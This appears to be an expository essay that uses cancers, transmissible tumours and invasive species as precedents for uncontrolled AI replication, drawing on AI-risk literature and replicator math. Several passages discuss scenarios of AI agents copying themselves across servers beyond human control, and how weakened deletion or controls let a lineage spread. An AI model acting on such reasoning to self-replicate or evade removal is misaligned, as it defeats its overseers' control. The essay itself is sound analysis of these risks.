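# Cancers, invasive species and computer worms as precedents for runaway AI replication

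## Replication, selection and spread without foresight

Cancers, invasive species and computer worms are populations of copies that grow inside a larger system and can badly damage it, although none of them plans anything. They raise the question of whether something can dominate its surroundings without planning to, and whether AI agents could do so. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision.

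A replicator is anything that leaves copies that can also leave copies, whether it copies itself or something else copies it. A lineage is an original and all its descendant copies. The host is the body, ecosystem, computer or service whose resources a replicator uses. Foresight means representing a future result and choosing an action because of it. Tumours and toads have no foresight, and neither did the Morris worm, the program that clogged much of the early internet in 1988.

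Many arguments for AI catastrophe, such as Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), assume a system that plans to gain power. These arguments usually rest on instrumental convergence, the idea that staying in existence and gathering resources help with almost any goal, so a capable enough system will pursue both. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, started from evolution instead and warned of AIs that "act as an invasive species". The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), finds it strange that the debate relies so heavily on instrumental convergence and so little on natural selection, which has a long record of producing selfish creatures and works on software as well as living things.

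### Lewontin's conditions

The standard account of what natural selection requires comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. According to Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, a population evolves while three conditions hold:

- Variation: individuals differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
- Differential fitness: the different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

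Evolution by natural selection does not require genes, scarcity or foresight. Any mechanism that makes offspring resemble their parents will do, including culture. Lewontin's example of selection without scarcity is a pair of bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use. If one divides faster, its share of the population rises, though neither strain takes anything from the other. Foresight is unnecessary because a trait spreads through its effects at the time, whatever it might lead to later. In the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith describes evolution as an accumulation of routine births, matings and deaths.

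Even molecules in a test tube can meet these conditions. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues mixed the chemical building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it, then added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced mutants, one of which resisted a chemical that slows RNA copying. With the chemical present, the original type took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0 minutes. Without it, both doubled every minute. If the rates with the chemical held for 41 minutes, the original would double ten times and the mutant about twenty, which would increase the ratio of mutants to originals roughly 1,400-fold. Because the mutant had an advantage only when the chemical was present, the experiment shows that a replicator's fitness depends on its environment and that a change in the environment can create or remove an advantage.

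Selection can also act at several levels at once, sometimes in conflicting directions. Lewontin's example is a mutant of the fungus *Aspergillus* known as "red". Inside a cell, the mutant particles suppress the normal ones and multiply in their place. A cell left with only mutant particles dies, but the particles cannot detect that their own spread is about to kill it. Selection thus favors the mutant particles within cells and acts against them among cells, and the two effects limit each other.

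Lewontin's three conditions can all hold without the population changing. Suppose that tall individuals have slightly more offspring than short ones, but that their offspring are slightly shorter than they are. Godfrey-Smith points out in the same chapter that these two tendencies can cancel out. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) therefore proposed two new formulations, while calling Lewontin's 1970 version perhaps the most cited of all. This gap matters little for AI. Hardly anyone doubts that AI systems vary, that new ones resemble old ones, or that some spread more than others, but it is harder to say what follows from that.

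### How a small advantage takes over

The simplest mathematical model of selection, the replicator dynamics, shows how much a slight edge can do. Take a large population of two types, A and B, which copy themselves exactly and all at once, with the parents dying afterwards. If $p$ is the share of type A, and $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the average numbers of copies that each type leaves, then A's share in the next generation is

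$$p' = \frac{p\,W_A}{p\,W_A + (1-p)\,W_B}$$

The ratio of A to B thus grows by a factor of $W_A/W_B$ every generation. If A begins as one individual in a million and leaves 5% more copies than B, the two types are equal in number when $1.05^n$ reaches about a million, at $n = \ln(10^6)/\ln(1.05)$, or about 283 generations.

A remains rare for most of that time. It makes up only about one in 10,000 of the population after 94 generations and one in a hundred after 189. It then needs another 94 generations to reach half the population, and 94 more to reach 99%. An observer who began to worry only when A passed 1% would be starting after two thirds of the generations it needs to reach half had already passed.

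How long this takes in days depends on the length of a generation. For bacteria that divide every twenty minutes, 283 generations is about four days; for an animal that breeds once a year, it is nearly three centuries. Hendrycks makes this point about AI, where someone can copy or modify a system in minutes, and generations do seem to matter more than years there. However, the model leaves out chance. In a population of exactly a million, A starts as a single individual, and a lineage that starts from one individual with a 5% advantage usually dies out, so the figure of 283 generations applies only when A's lineage survives.

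### Growth in numbers and the reproduction number

The formula gives only each type's share of the population, and a type's share can grow while the whole population dies out. Suppose A leaves 0.945 copies on average and B leaves 0.9. A still has its 5% advantage, and by the formula it still draws level with B after 283 generations, but both types are shrinking and any realistic population would have vanished long before then.

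Whether the population grows is a matter of the reproduction number, R: the average number of new copies or infections that each existing one produces before it is lost. Spread is sustained when R is above 1. Below 1, each round is smaller than the one before. Suppose that R is 0.9 and that 100 infected machines, or 100 escaped animals, arrive from outside. They produce 90 new cases, those produce 81, and so on. The sum is

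$$100 + 90 + 81 + \dots = \frac{100}{1 - 0.9} = 1{,}000$$

So the outbreak ends after about 1,000 cases in total, including the arrivals themselves. By the 44th round, the expected number of new cases has fallen below one. If R were 1.1, that round alone would bring about 6,600 new cases, and the rounds would keep growing until hosts ran short or someone intervened.

A small practical change can move R from 0.9 to 1.1. R is roughly the rate at which each copy produces new ones multiplied by how long that copy lasts. A program that makes one successful copy every ten days has an R of 0.9 if defenders delete each copy after nine days on average, and 1.1 if they take eleven. A lineage can therefore start to spread because controls have weakened, even if the program itself has not improved.

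Since R is an average, a lineage with R above 1 may still die out by chance. If the number of copies varies randomly around this average (following a Poisson distribution), a single introduction with R of 1.1 fails about 82% of the time. The chance that a hundred separate introductions all fail is less than one in a hundred million, so repeated release can make an unlikely invasion nearly certain.

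### Growth is not adaptation

A population of replicators grows if R, the average number of new copies each one produces, is above 1. Adaptation, the build-up of traits that help a replicator survive or spread, also requires inherited variation. Discussions of runaway AI often conflate growth and adaptation, but the two require different evidence.

Replicators often multiply without adapting. Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, note that most computer viruses reproduce at differing rates but have no source of variation, so later copies work no better than the original. Such programs have still done harm. The rabbits that European settlers brought to Australia did vary, but selection had little to do with their numbers during the early boom. Godfrey-Smith describes the fittest rabbits multiplying along with many of the less fit. One type's growth has to come at another's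 expense only when food and space run short.

Complex adaptations such as eyes evolve through repeated rounds of mutation and selection. Selection alone can only sort variants that already exist, and mutation alone almost never produces anything so intricate. Godfrey-Smith explains how the two together can produce an eye by considering the number of animals in which the next useful mutation could arise. Suppose that an eye needs one last mutation, which must arise in an animal that already has all the others, and that this mutation occurs once in a million births. If only a handful of animals have the other parts, the wait will be very long. If selection has already spread those parts to a million animals, the last one should arise about once a generation. Selection needs no foresight to do this, because spreading each improvement gives the next one more animals in which to arise.

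Growth and adaptation therefore reinforce each other, which makes a lineage with R below 1 more dangerous than it looks. The 100 introductions above produced 900 copies. If one copy in 10,000 happened to have a change that raised R above 1, there would be about a 9% chance of at least one such change before the outbreak ended. With R at 0.99, the same introductions would produce 9,900 copies, and the chance would be 63%. Many of the improved copies would still die out by chance. A program that copies itself exactly would have no chance of such a change in either case, and its R could rise above 1 only if its surroundings changed or a person edited the code.

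### More and less Darwinian

Inherited variation is a matter of degree. Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) replaced the yes-or-no test with "Darwinian spaces", graphs that place a population by how strongly it has each of several features. In a 2011 symposium on the book with Sterelny and colleagues, the philosopher Daniel Dennett lists the main features and explains what goes wrong when a population has them only weakly.

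If copying fidelity is low, errors destroy improvements faster than selection can accumulate them. Selection also has little to act on when copies vary little. When a copy's success barely depends on its own traits, the outcome is close to random, which biologists call drift. The smoothness of the landscape also matters, meaning whether small changes in a design cause small changes in its success. If they cause large jumps instead, a population cannot improve gradually and gets stuck. The paradigm cases of evolution have high copying fidelity, ample variation, success that depends strongly on traits, and a smooth landscape.

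Body cells vary, inherit traits and divide at different rates, so they meet Lewontin's conditions. Yet *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* cites the philosopher Pierre-Luc Germain's view that they fall short of a paradigm Darwinian population. According to Dennett, one reason is that a cell's location (in the ovary or testis, or elsewhere), rather than any merit of the cell, determines whether its descendants reach the next generation of animals. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, in its review of the book, gives a similar example from culture, a tune that spreads because a record company can distribute and advertise it, whatever its quality.

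AI systems are hard to place in a Darwinian space. Digital copying is nearly exact, so most variation would have to come from another source. Boudry and Friederich ask whether that source would be random change or deliberate changes by designers. They also note that engineers replace whole designs at once and borrow freely from rival systems, which tangles the lines of descent. A model's success, like the tune's, may also owe a good deal to its maker's marketing. These points affect how well selection could build new abilities into AI systems. They matter much less for how far an existing system could spread, since a worm with no variation, at the very edge of a Darwinian space, can still have an R above 1.

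### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

Lewontin's conditions can be met whether or not people do the selecting, so they apply to both wild wolves and spaniels bred in a kennel. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes two settings in which AI could evolve. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and decide which systems to copy. For example, a company acts as a breeder when it trains several versions of a model, keeps the one with the best test results and builds the next generation from it. In an ecosystem scenario, systems copy themselves in an open environment, and success means surviving there. An example would be agents that copied themselves from server to server and passed on their differences to their copies, without anyone choosing among them.

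Boudry and Friederich make nearly the same distinction with the words "domesticated" and "feral", based on who controls reproduction. A feral population descends from a bred or designed lineage but now reproduces without human direction. House cats are an in-between case, since people feed them but most choose their own mates. Domesticated lineages can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich also describe a possibility that fits neither scenario well, in which AI systems plan their own successors, so that humans have lost control of the copying but the selection is not blind.

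Mixed cases are easy to imagine. A firm might let its agents launch copies of themselves within a fixed budget. People would then set the limit, and the agents would decide when to copy. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but think it will be hard for regulators to use until someone turns it into measurable thresholds for when a deployment is evolvable enough to need controls.

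## Cancers: cell lineages that escape the body's controls

A cancer is a lineage of the body's own cells that keeps multiplying when the body's controls should have stopped it. Rabbits and computer worms reach their hosts from outside, but a tumour begins as a working part of its host and keeps almost all of the host's genes. Any dividing cell could in principle start a tumour, and a body has trillions of cells, so we need to explain both why cancer occurs and why it is rare.

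### From one cell to a tumour

*The Clonal Evolution of Tumor Cell Populations* (Nowell, 1976), the paper that made evolution central to cancer research, argued that most tumours descend from a single cell. Part of the evidence came from women who had inherited two versions of the gene for an enzyme, G6PD, one on each X chromosome. Each cell in a woman's body uses only one of her two X chromosomes, so normal tissue is a mixture of cells making one version of the enzyme or the other. The cells of a tumour typically all made the same version, as they would if they shared an ancestor.

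In Nowell's model, a change in one normal cell gives it a growth advantage over its neighbours. The cell's descendants form a clone, a population of cells with a single ancestor, and make more genetic errors per division than normal cells do. Nearly all the resulting variants die, because their metabolism works badly or the immune system destroys them. Occasionally, a variant outgrows both the normal cells and the older tumour cells, and its descendants dominate until a more successful variant appears.

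Doctors can observe this in chronic granulocytic leukaemia. The disease usually runs a mild course for several years and then accelerates, often as cells with additional chromosome changes become the main population. The changes are not wholly random. In a series of virus-induced rat tumours, the cells tended to gain an extra chromosome 7, then 13, then 12. Nowell cautioned that such correlations did not prove that the chromosome changes made the tumours more malignant.

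*A Darwinian Perspective on Tumor Evolution* (Carnero, 2026), a recent review, keeps Nowell's outline but gives more weight to changes that don't alter the DNA sequence. For example, a shortage of oxygen can push tumour cells back into a less specialised, stem-cell-like state. Cells can pass such states on to their descendants and can also leave them, which lets a tumour adapt without new mutations.

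### How the controls fail

Biologists often describe these controls with a framework that Douglas Hanahan and Robert Weinberg proposed in 2000. It listed six abilities that cells acquire as they become cancerous. Hanahan's latest version, *Hallmarks of cancer* (2026), lists nine abilities, five characteristics that make them easier to acquire, and seven classes of normal cell that can help a tumour grow, according to Cell Press' *A framework for understanding (and researching) what causes human cancers*.

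A normal cell divides when it receives signals to do so. The Jackson Laboratory's *The Hallmarks of Cancer* (2026) describes the RAS proteins, which relay such signals, as switches in the cell's membrane. Some mutations lock these switches on. Other genes restrain division. When something damages a cell's DNA, the protein p53 activates a second protein, p21, which halts division until the cell repairs the damage or destroys itself. More than half of human cancers involve TP53, the gene for p53. A cell without working p53 keeps dividing with damaged DNA, so it accumulates mutations faster.

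Programmed cell death, or self-destruction, is itself a control, and tumour cells often resist it by overproducing the proteins that block it. Another control limits how many times a cell can divide. Chromosomes have protective caps, called telomeres, that shorten with each division, and the cell stops dividing once they have worn down. Cancer cells commonly rebuild the caps, which removes the limit.

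A growing tumour also needs oxygen and nutrients, and many tumours release substances that make new blood vessels grow towards them. Cells that break through the boundaries of their tissue can travel through the blood or lymph and start tumours elsewhere, a process called metastasis.

Immune cells destroy many abnormal cells before any of this happens. However, the body keeps immune attacks short because a long one would damage healthy tissue. After a while, the attacking cells enter a subdued state called exhaustion. Conditions inside a tumour can bring on this state, which benefits the tumour.

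The order in which the controls fail varies between cancers. The best-known sequence is in bowel cancer, where Carnero describes how the genes APC, KRAS and TP53 mutate in turn as a benign polyp becomes an invasive tumour.

A cell is very unlikely to lose several controls at once. If five must fail, and each fails independently in one cell in 100,000, the chance that all five have failed in a given cell is one in $10^{25}$. Even a body of 30 trillion cells would almost never contain such a cell. But clonal expansion lets the failures accumulate one at a time. If the first failure lets a cell multiply into 100,000 descendants, about one of them should also have the second failure, and that cell can multiply in turn. Five layers of control therefore give much less protection than their combined failure rate suggests, provided that each failure lets the lineage grow a little.

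### Mutant clones in healthy tissue

Clonal expansion is not enough to cause cancer, because most old people have expanded clones but not cancer. Martincorena, Fowler and colleagues (2018), in *Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age*, took oesophagus lining from nine deceased organ donors aged 20 to 75. They cut it into 844 samples of two square millimetres each and sequenced 74 cancer genes in every sample. None of the donors had a known oesophageal disease, and the tissue looked normal under the microscope. Yet in the middle-aged and elderly donors, 12% to 80% of the cells had mutations in NOTCH1, and 2% to 37% had them in TP53.

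The researchers could tell that many of these clones had spread because of their mutations rather than by luck. They compared mutations that change a protein with mutations in the same genes that leave it unaltered. If the protein changes made no difference to the cell, clones with either kind of mutation should have grown large enough to detect equally often, after allowing for how often each kind arises. In 14 genes, protein-changing mutations appeared more often than expected. The team estimated that about 17 square centimetres of lining contained some 3,900 driver mutations, which help a cell outgrow its neighbours. That is comparable to the number found by sequencing more than 1,000 cancers.

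In *High burden and pervasive positive selection of somatic mutations*, Martincorena, Roshan and colleagues (2015) sequenced 234 small biopsies of normal, sun-exposed skin from four people and found driver mutations there too, in about a quarter of the cells. Ultraviolet light had caused most of those mutations, so sun-exposed skin might have been a special case. But the oesophagus gets no sunlight, and although its cells had only about a tenth as many mutations as the skin cells, they had a higher density of cancer-associated ones, which points to stronger selection.

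The most widespread clones in the oesophagus do not seem to be the most dangerous. NOTCH1 mutations occur in about 10% of squamous cancers there, less than their share of the healthy lining in most of the older donors. TP53 mutations are present in over 90% of these cancers but in a minority of normal cells. *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium* (2023) reports that NOTCH1 mutations help a clone spread through normal tissue but impair tumour growth, which probably explains their lower share in cancers. In mice, competition from mutant clones in the surrounding tissue even removes most new oesophageal tumours, a result discussed in the review *Precision Oncology*. So a lineage can take over most of a tissue without harming its host, and may even protect the host.

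Anatomy also limits how far a clone can spread. Mutant blood cells can circulate through the whole body, and sensitive tests detect expanded clones in nearly everyone over 75. The lining of the colon is divided into tiny separate pits called crypts, and the cells in each crypt descend from one stem cell. A mutant lineage there can have a reproduction number (R) above 1 until it fills its crypt, after which its cells only replace one another. *Somatic mutations and clonal evolution in normal tissues and cancer development* (Yoshida, 2026) reports that mutants rarely spread from one crypt to the next and that only about 1% of normal colon lining carries driver mutations.

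Clones that do progress to cancer usually take decades. Yoshida describes a group of blood disorders that appear, on average, about 30 years after the first driver mutation. Each year, between 0.5% and 1% of people with detectable mutant blood clones of any kind develop a blood cancer. Some driver mutations in the lining of the womb arise before the age of ten.

Nobody knows why so few clones become cancers. Chance must play a part, since most cells never acquire the remaining mutations. A cell's surroundings also matter. For example, some mutations help bowel cells survive chronic inflammation but seem to be a disadvantage in a tumour. *Beyond mutation burden*, an October 2026 article, notes that well-known cancer mutations alone are not enough to turn normal human cells malignant, and argues that the state of the tissue may determine whether a clone stays harmless.

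### Peto's paradox

Larger animals have more cells that could turn cancerous, and longer-lived animals have more time to develop cancer. In the 1970s, the epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out that larger species nonetheless do not seem to have higher cancer rates, a puzzle now called Peto's paradox.

*Trans-Scale Insights into Variability in Radiation Cancer Risk*, a 2025 review, compares humans with whales about 1,000 times heavier and mice about 1,000 times lighter. Suppose that 40% of people get cancer, and that cells in all three species have the same lifetime risk of becoming cancerous. A whale with 1,000 times as many cells as a human would have a $0.6^{1000}$ chance of avoiding cancer, which is effectively zero. A mouse with a thousandth as many cells as a human would have a cancer risk of about one in 2,000, even before allowing for its short life. But whales live for decades,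 and cancer is common in laboratory mice. Within a species, cancer risk does rise with size. Lynch (2025), in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, notes that tall people get more cancer than short people.

Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, challenged the paradox. They compared species of amphibians, birds, mammals and reptiles, accounting for how they are related, and found that larger species have more cancer. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, replied that Butler's team had misunderstood Peto. In their reading, Peto predicted that risk should rise in line with the number of cells, so the paradox can hold even if size has some effect. Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, likewise argues that a small rise does not resolve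 the paradox, because the predicted rise is so large.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because cancer can become somewhat more common with body size and still fall far short of what cell numbers predict. Estimates of the rise depend on statistical choices, which *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* examines by reanalysing the paradox. Butler and colleagues also found that changes in body size among birds and mammals accompanied the evolution of stronger controls on cell growth, which would help explain why the rise is not steeper.

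Elephants, for instance, have 20 copies of the TP53 gene. A slower metabolism may also help, since it produces fewer of the chemicals that damage DNA. However, metabolic rate rises roughly with body mass to the power of 3/4, so an animal 1,000 times heavier uses energy about 5.6 times more slowly per kilogram, which could offset only a small part of a thousandfold increase in cells. A host can therefore grow much larger without being overrun only if its controls also improve. In animals, natural selection improved those controls over many generations, because individuals with weaker controls were more likely to die of cancer.

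### How treatment selects for resistance

Cancer treatment gives resistant cells an advantage, much as the chemical in Spiegelman's test tubes favoured resistant RNA. Suppose one cell in ten million resists a drug. A tumour of a billion cells would then contain about 100 resistant cells before treatment began. If the drug killed all the others, a scan might look clear, but the 100 survivors would need only about 23 doublings to restore the tumour to its old size, and the same drug would no longer work against it.

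Carnero gives the example of lung tumours that depend on a mutant form of EGFR, a receptor that passes growth signals into the cell. Drugs that block the receptor can shrink the tumour, but a few of its cells may already have a further mutation, T790M, that makes them resistant. Treatment can also add to the variation that selection acts on. Nowell warned in 1976 that chemotherapy and radiation cause new mutations in tumour cells and also weaken the immune system.

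Resistance does not always defeat treatment. Nowell suggested that researchers looking for a weakness common to many patients should study the tumours with the fewest genetic changes. Chronic granulocytic leukaemia, now usually called chronic myeloid leukaemia, turned out to have such a weakness. Most patients' tumours depend on one fused gene, and imatinib, a drug that blocks the gene's product, can reverse the disease.

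For more varied tumours, doctors often combine drugs. If one cell in ten million resists each of two drugs, and resistance to each arises independently, only one cell in 100 trillion resists both, so a tumour of a billion cells will probably contain none. The calculation fails if a single change protects against both drugs, or if doctors give the drugs one after the other, which lets resistance build up in steps. Hanahan proposes a related strategy of attacking several of a tumour's acquired abilities at once.

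In adaptive therapy, by contrast, doctors deliberately leave some drug-sensitive cells alive, because these compete with the resistant cells for space and nutrients. Jingsong Zhang, Robert Gatenby and colleagues at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida tried it on men with advanced prostate cancer. They gave the men abiraterone, a drug that stops the body from making hormones that stimulate the tumour's growth. They paused the drug when a patient's PSA, a blood protein that roughly tracks tumour size, had fallen to half its starting level, and resumed it when PSA returned to the starting level.

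In results from 2022, they compared 17 men on this schedule with 16 similar patients who took the drug continuously. The median time before the cancer progressed was 33.5 months on the adaptive schedule and 14.3 months on the continuous one. Median survival was 58.5 and 31.3 months, respectively. The men on the adaptive schedule were off the drug about 46% of the time.

These are large differences, but the trial was small and did not assign patients to the two schedules at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In a larger melanoma trial, Alain Algazi and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 206 patients to take a pair of targeted drugs either continuously or for five weeks at a time with three-week breaks. The cancer progressed after a median of 9.0 months with continuous treatment and 5.5 months with breaks. The breaks came at fixed times regardless of how the tumour was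 responding, so the trial did not test adaptive therapy, but it does show that pausing treatment can make a cancer progress sooner. Adaptive therapy can work only if sensitive cells hold resistant ones back, and that may vary from one cancer to another.

### Tumours that outlived their hosts

An ordinary tumour dies with its host, and the advantages its cells have accumulated are lost. The next patient's tumour starts from a normal cell and has to acquire them again. A few lineages have avoided this by moving to new hosts. *Evolution of transmissible cancers* (Reeve and Pfennig, 2024) counts eight host species in which living cancer cells pass from animal to animal: dogs, Tasmanian devils and six kinds of bivalve shellfish.

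Canine transmissible venereal tumour, a cancer of dogs, spreads mainly through mating. DNA comparisons confirmed that the tumours in dogs around the world belong to a single clone and do not descend from their hosts' own cells (Weiss 2018, *Open questions*). Weiss puts the clone's age at 8,000 to 11,000 years. Adrian Baez-Ortega and colleagues (2019) later sequenced 546 of these tumours and estimated 4,000 to 8,500 years. By either estimate, the lineage has outlived the dog in which it arose by thousands of years.

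Most dogs survive the tumour, which often grows quickly and then shrinks. Experiments in 1906 showed that recovered dogs were immune to it. Weiss suggests that a deadlier tumour might not have lasted, because an infected female may have to survive until she is next in heat to pass it on. The tumour may have been more dangerous to dog populations that had never been exposed to it. The native dogs of the Americas almost vanished after Europeans brought their own, and one hypothesis is that this cancer was responsible.

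The lineage's cells have taken in mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, from their hosts at least five times. Yet Baez-Ortega and colleagues found little sign that selection was still improving the lineage, and concluded that most of its later genetic changes had spread by chance. A lineage that already spreads well can last for thousands of years with little further adaptation.

Tasmanian devils have two such cancers. Biologists discovered one in 1996 and the other later. Devils often bite one another on the face, which transfers the cells, and the resulting tumours are usually fatal. The two cancers threaten the survival of the species. Researchers disagree about whether the epidemic is slowing. Austin Patton and colleagues (2020) estimated from tumour genomes that the R of the older cancer had fallen from about 3.5 to about 1. Maximilian Stammnitz and colleagues (2024) reanalysed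 the work and concluded that errors in identifying the mutations had invalidated the estimate.

Clams, mussels and cockles get a contagious form of leukaemia. They feed by filtering seawater, and they take in cancer cells that other animals have shed. The cells can therefore spread between hosts that never touch, as long as they survive in the water. In at least one case, a lineage of this cancer lives in a different species from the one in which it arose.

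One human tumour has also outlived its host, though only with people's help. In 1951, doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore took cells from the cervical cancer of Henrietta Lacks, who died later that year. The cells kept dividing in the laboratory, and researchers worldwide now grow them under the name HeLa. They have also contaminated other cell cultures, because a few stray cells carried on a pipette can outgrow the cells that belong there.

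In the 1960s the geneticist Stanley Gartler examined 18 supposedly separate human cell lines and found the same variant of the enzyme G6PD in all of them. The variant is common in people of African descent, as Lacks was, and very rare in white people, yet some of the lines were said to have come from white donors. This suggested that HeLa cells had contaminated the cultures. Researchers have since found that more than a hundred other lines thought to be distinct are really HeLa. Scientists grow HeLa cells on purpose, but the contamination was accidental, and it went unnoticed for years because the cultures kept growing and looked plausible. HeLa still depends on people and would die out if laboratories stopped feeding it.

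### Why contagious cancers are rare

Cancer kills about ten million people a year, yet nobody has found a cancer cell lineage that circulates among people. In the known cases of transmission between people, the cancer was passed on only once or twice. A mother's cancer cells occasionally cross the placenta into her fetus, and choriocarcinoma, which usually arises from placental tissue, can invade the mother.

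To spread to another animal, a tumour has to shed many living cells, those cells have to survive the move, and the new host has to fail to reject them. Reeve and Pfennig add that a cancer may kill its host before it can spread. Dogs and Tasmanian devils provide unusually good routes, since mating dogs can stay locked together for half an hour or more and devils bite each other's faces.

The immune system is probably the main obstacle to cancers spreading from one vertebrate to another. Vertebrate cells display molecules that differ between individuals, which is why patients reject mismatched transplants. Reeve and Pfennig suggest that Tasmanian devils are so alike genetically that their bodies may fail to recognise another devil's cells as foreign. But Weiss points out that devils reject skin grafts from one another, so genetic similarity cannot be the whole explanation, and infers that the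 tumours have lost some of the molecules that would mark them as foreign, or make less of them. Weiss also suspects that animals evolved these recognition systems partly as protection against parasitic cells.

Contagious cancers may be more common than the known cases suggest. Biologists have looked for them in few wild species, and recognised the shellfish leukaemias as contagious only recently. A lineage that died out after infecting ten animals would probably have left no record. The known cases therefore show that escape is possible, but not how often it happens or how often it fails.

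Reeve and Pfennig propose that some of these cancers are more than accidents. A stretch of DNA that triggers tumours might leave more copies of itself by spreading to other animals when it is unlikely to pass to the host's own offspring. This would not require foresight, since selection could favour DNA that triggers tumours only in some conditions. The idea is untested, and the usual view remains that cancer is a malfunction of the body.

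### Rainey's comparison with AI

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey uses transmissible cancers to think about AI. He is interested in events that create a new kind of individual, as when single cells became parts of animals that reproduce as a whole. Biologists usually explain these events as separate lineages joining. Rainey asks whether the new part could instead come from inside a lineage, which he calls an autogenic transition.

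Most things that a lineage produces remain part of it or dependent on it. A duplicated gene stays in the genome, and tools and languages need people to maintain them. Transmissible cancers are Rainey's clearest example of something made inside an organism becoming a separate population that evolves by itself. Conversely, in experiments with microbes, mutant cells that exploited their group ended up helping it reproduce by founding new groups.

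Humans made AI, so in Rainey's terms it too is a product of the lineage it might one day change. Rainey considers three ways this could happen. In one, AI systems last for a long time without reproducing, retain improvements from one version to the next, and shape the conditions in which people live and have children. Today's large language models broadly fit this description. In another, AI systems copy themselves, vary and evolve as independent lineages, which might then form partnerships with humans. This scenario is the closest to a transmissible cancer, but Rainey focuses on how humans and AI systems might come to depend on each other.

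The remaining route would make AI part of human inheritance. Rainey imagines a society that gives every child an AI system derived from its parents' systems. Families with some kinds of system might then have more children than families with others, and selection would act on the pairing of human and AI. Rainey considers this route the best candidate for an autogenic transition. It would be slow, because such selection works at the pace of human generations, while AI systems change within months.

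Companies could change faster. They vary and compete, but they do not usually produce offspring that resemble them. If a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions were all stored in an AI system, someone could copy that system into a new setting and recruit new staff around it. Competition would then favor the combinations of system and staff that most reliably produced similar companies, and Rainey expects those combinations to select, train and keep people who comply with the system.

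Rainey warns that the lineage that begins such a transition need not end up in charge. Mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria, but they now live inside other cells, have lost most of their genes, and are controlled by the cell's nucleus. Humans could end up in a similar position, essential but subordinate. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), a summary of the paper, stresses that the research only sets out how a human–AI transition could be recognised and does not predict one.

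Transmissible cancers support the first part of Rainey's argument better than the rest, because they show that a lineage can break away from the organism that produced it and persist on its own. The claim that such a lineage could later merge with its host into a new individual rests on the microbe experiments and the history of mitochondria. No known transmissible cancer has become part of how its host reproduces, even though the one in dogs has had thousands of years to do so.

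## Invasive species: records of organisms moved to new places

Contagious cancers are rare partly because tumour cells seldom survive a move from one animal to another. Whole organisms survive being moved much more often, and people have carried them around the world for centuries. An invasive species is one that people have moved outside its natural range, on purpose or by accident, and that has spread there and done harm. In its natural range, predators, diseases and competitors usually limit the species, so its reproduction number (R) averages about 1 over the long run. In a place without those limits, R can rise well above 1 before the species has changed.

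### The stages of an invasion

Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2023), in *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species*, divide an invasion into transport, introduction, establishment and spread. They wrote for IPBES, an intergovernmental body that advises on biodiversity. People carry organisms to a new region, where the organisms escape or are released. A population is established once it sustains itself without further arrivals, which requires an average R of at least 1. It may then spread, and if it harms native species or ecosystems, biologists call it invasive rather than merely alien.

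People often start invasions without knowing it. Ships take on ballast water in one port and discharge it in another, which is how zebra mussels reached the Great Lakes. Seeds of parthenium weed arrived in several countries in shipments of food aid. Many other introductions were deliberate. Horticulture, for example, was a route for 46% of the world's invasive plants.

### How many introductions succeed

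Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter (1996) proposed the tens rule, a rule of thumb that about one in ten imported species escapes into the wild, one in ten of those establishes a population, and one in ten established species becomes a pest. Under this rule, about one in a thousand imported species becomes a pest. By "one in ten" they meant anything from 5% to 20%.

Most later counts have given higher rates, especially for vertebrates. Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer (2005) studied freshwater fish, mammals and birds that people had moved between Europe and North America. About half of the introduced species became established, and about half of those spread. *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds* (Jeschke, 2008) found that mammals and birds also exceeded the rates in the tens rule worldwide. *Global assessment of establishment success for amphibian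 and reptile invaders* (Ferreira, Callahan and colleagues, 2012) counted 206 successful introductions of amphibians and 165 failures, a success rate of 56%.

Plants and invertebrates seem to succeed less often than vertebrates, but more often than the rule predicts. Jeschke and Petr Pyšek proposed a figure of 25% for them, according to *Resident Parasitoids and Biotic Resistance to Invasive Species in Hawaiʻi*. NE CASC, a climate adaptation centre in the northeastern United States, suggests a "twenties rule" for the last step in plants, because on average 17% to 25% of established alien plant species become invasive. The average in its own region is only 11.1%.

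Many of the establishment rates are probably too high, because failed introductions are seldom recorded. *Overestimation of establishment success of non-native birds in Hawaii and Britain* (Rodriguez-Cabal, Williamson and Simberloff, 2012) compared records of bird introductions with those in an earlier study and concluded that missing failures had inflated the success rate. Suppose that 100 species arrive and ten establish. If naturalists record all ten successes but only one in nine failures, the records will show ten of each, and a true success rate of 10% will look like 50%.

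Thousands of plant-eating insects from abroad arrive in the United States every year, but few establish populations, according to a National Academies Press volume. The volume estimates that 10% of introduced insect species do so, but nobody can count all the arrivals that died unseen.

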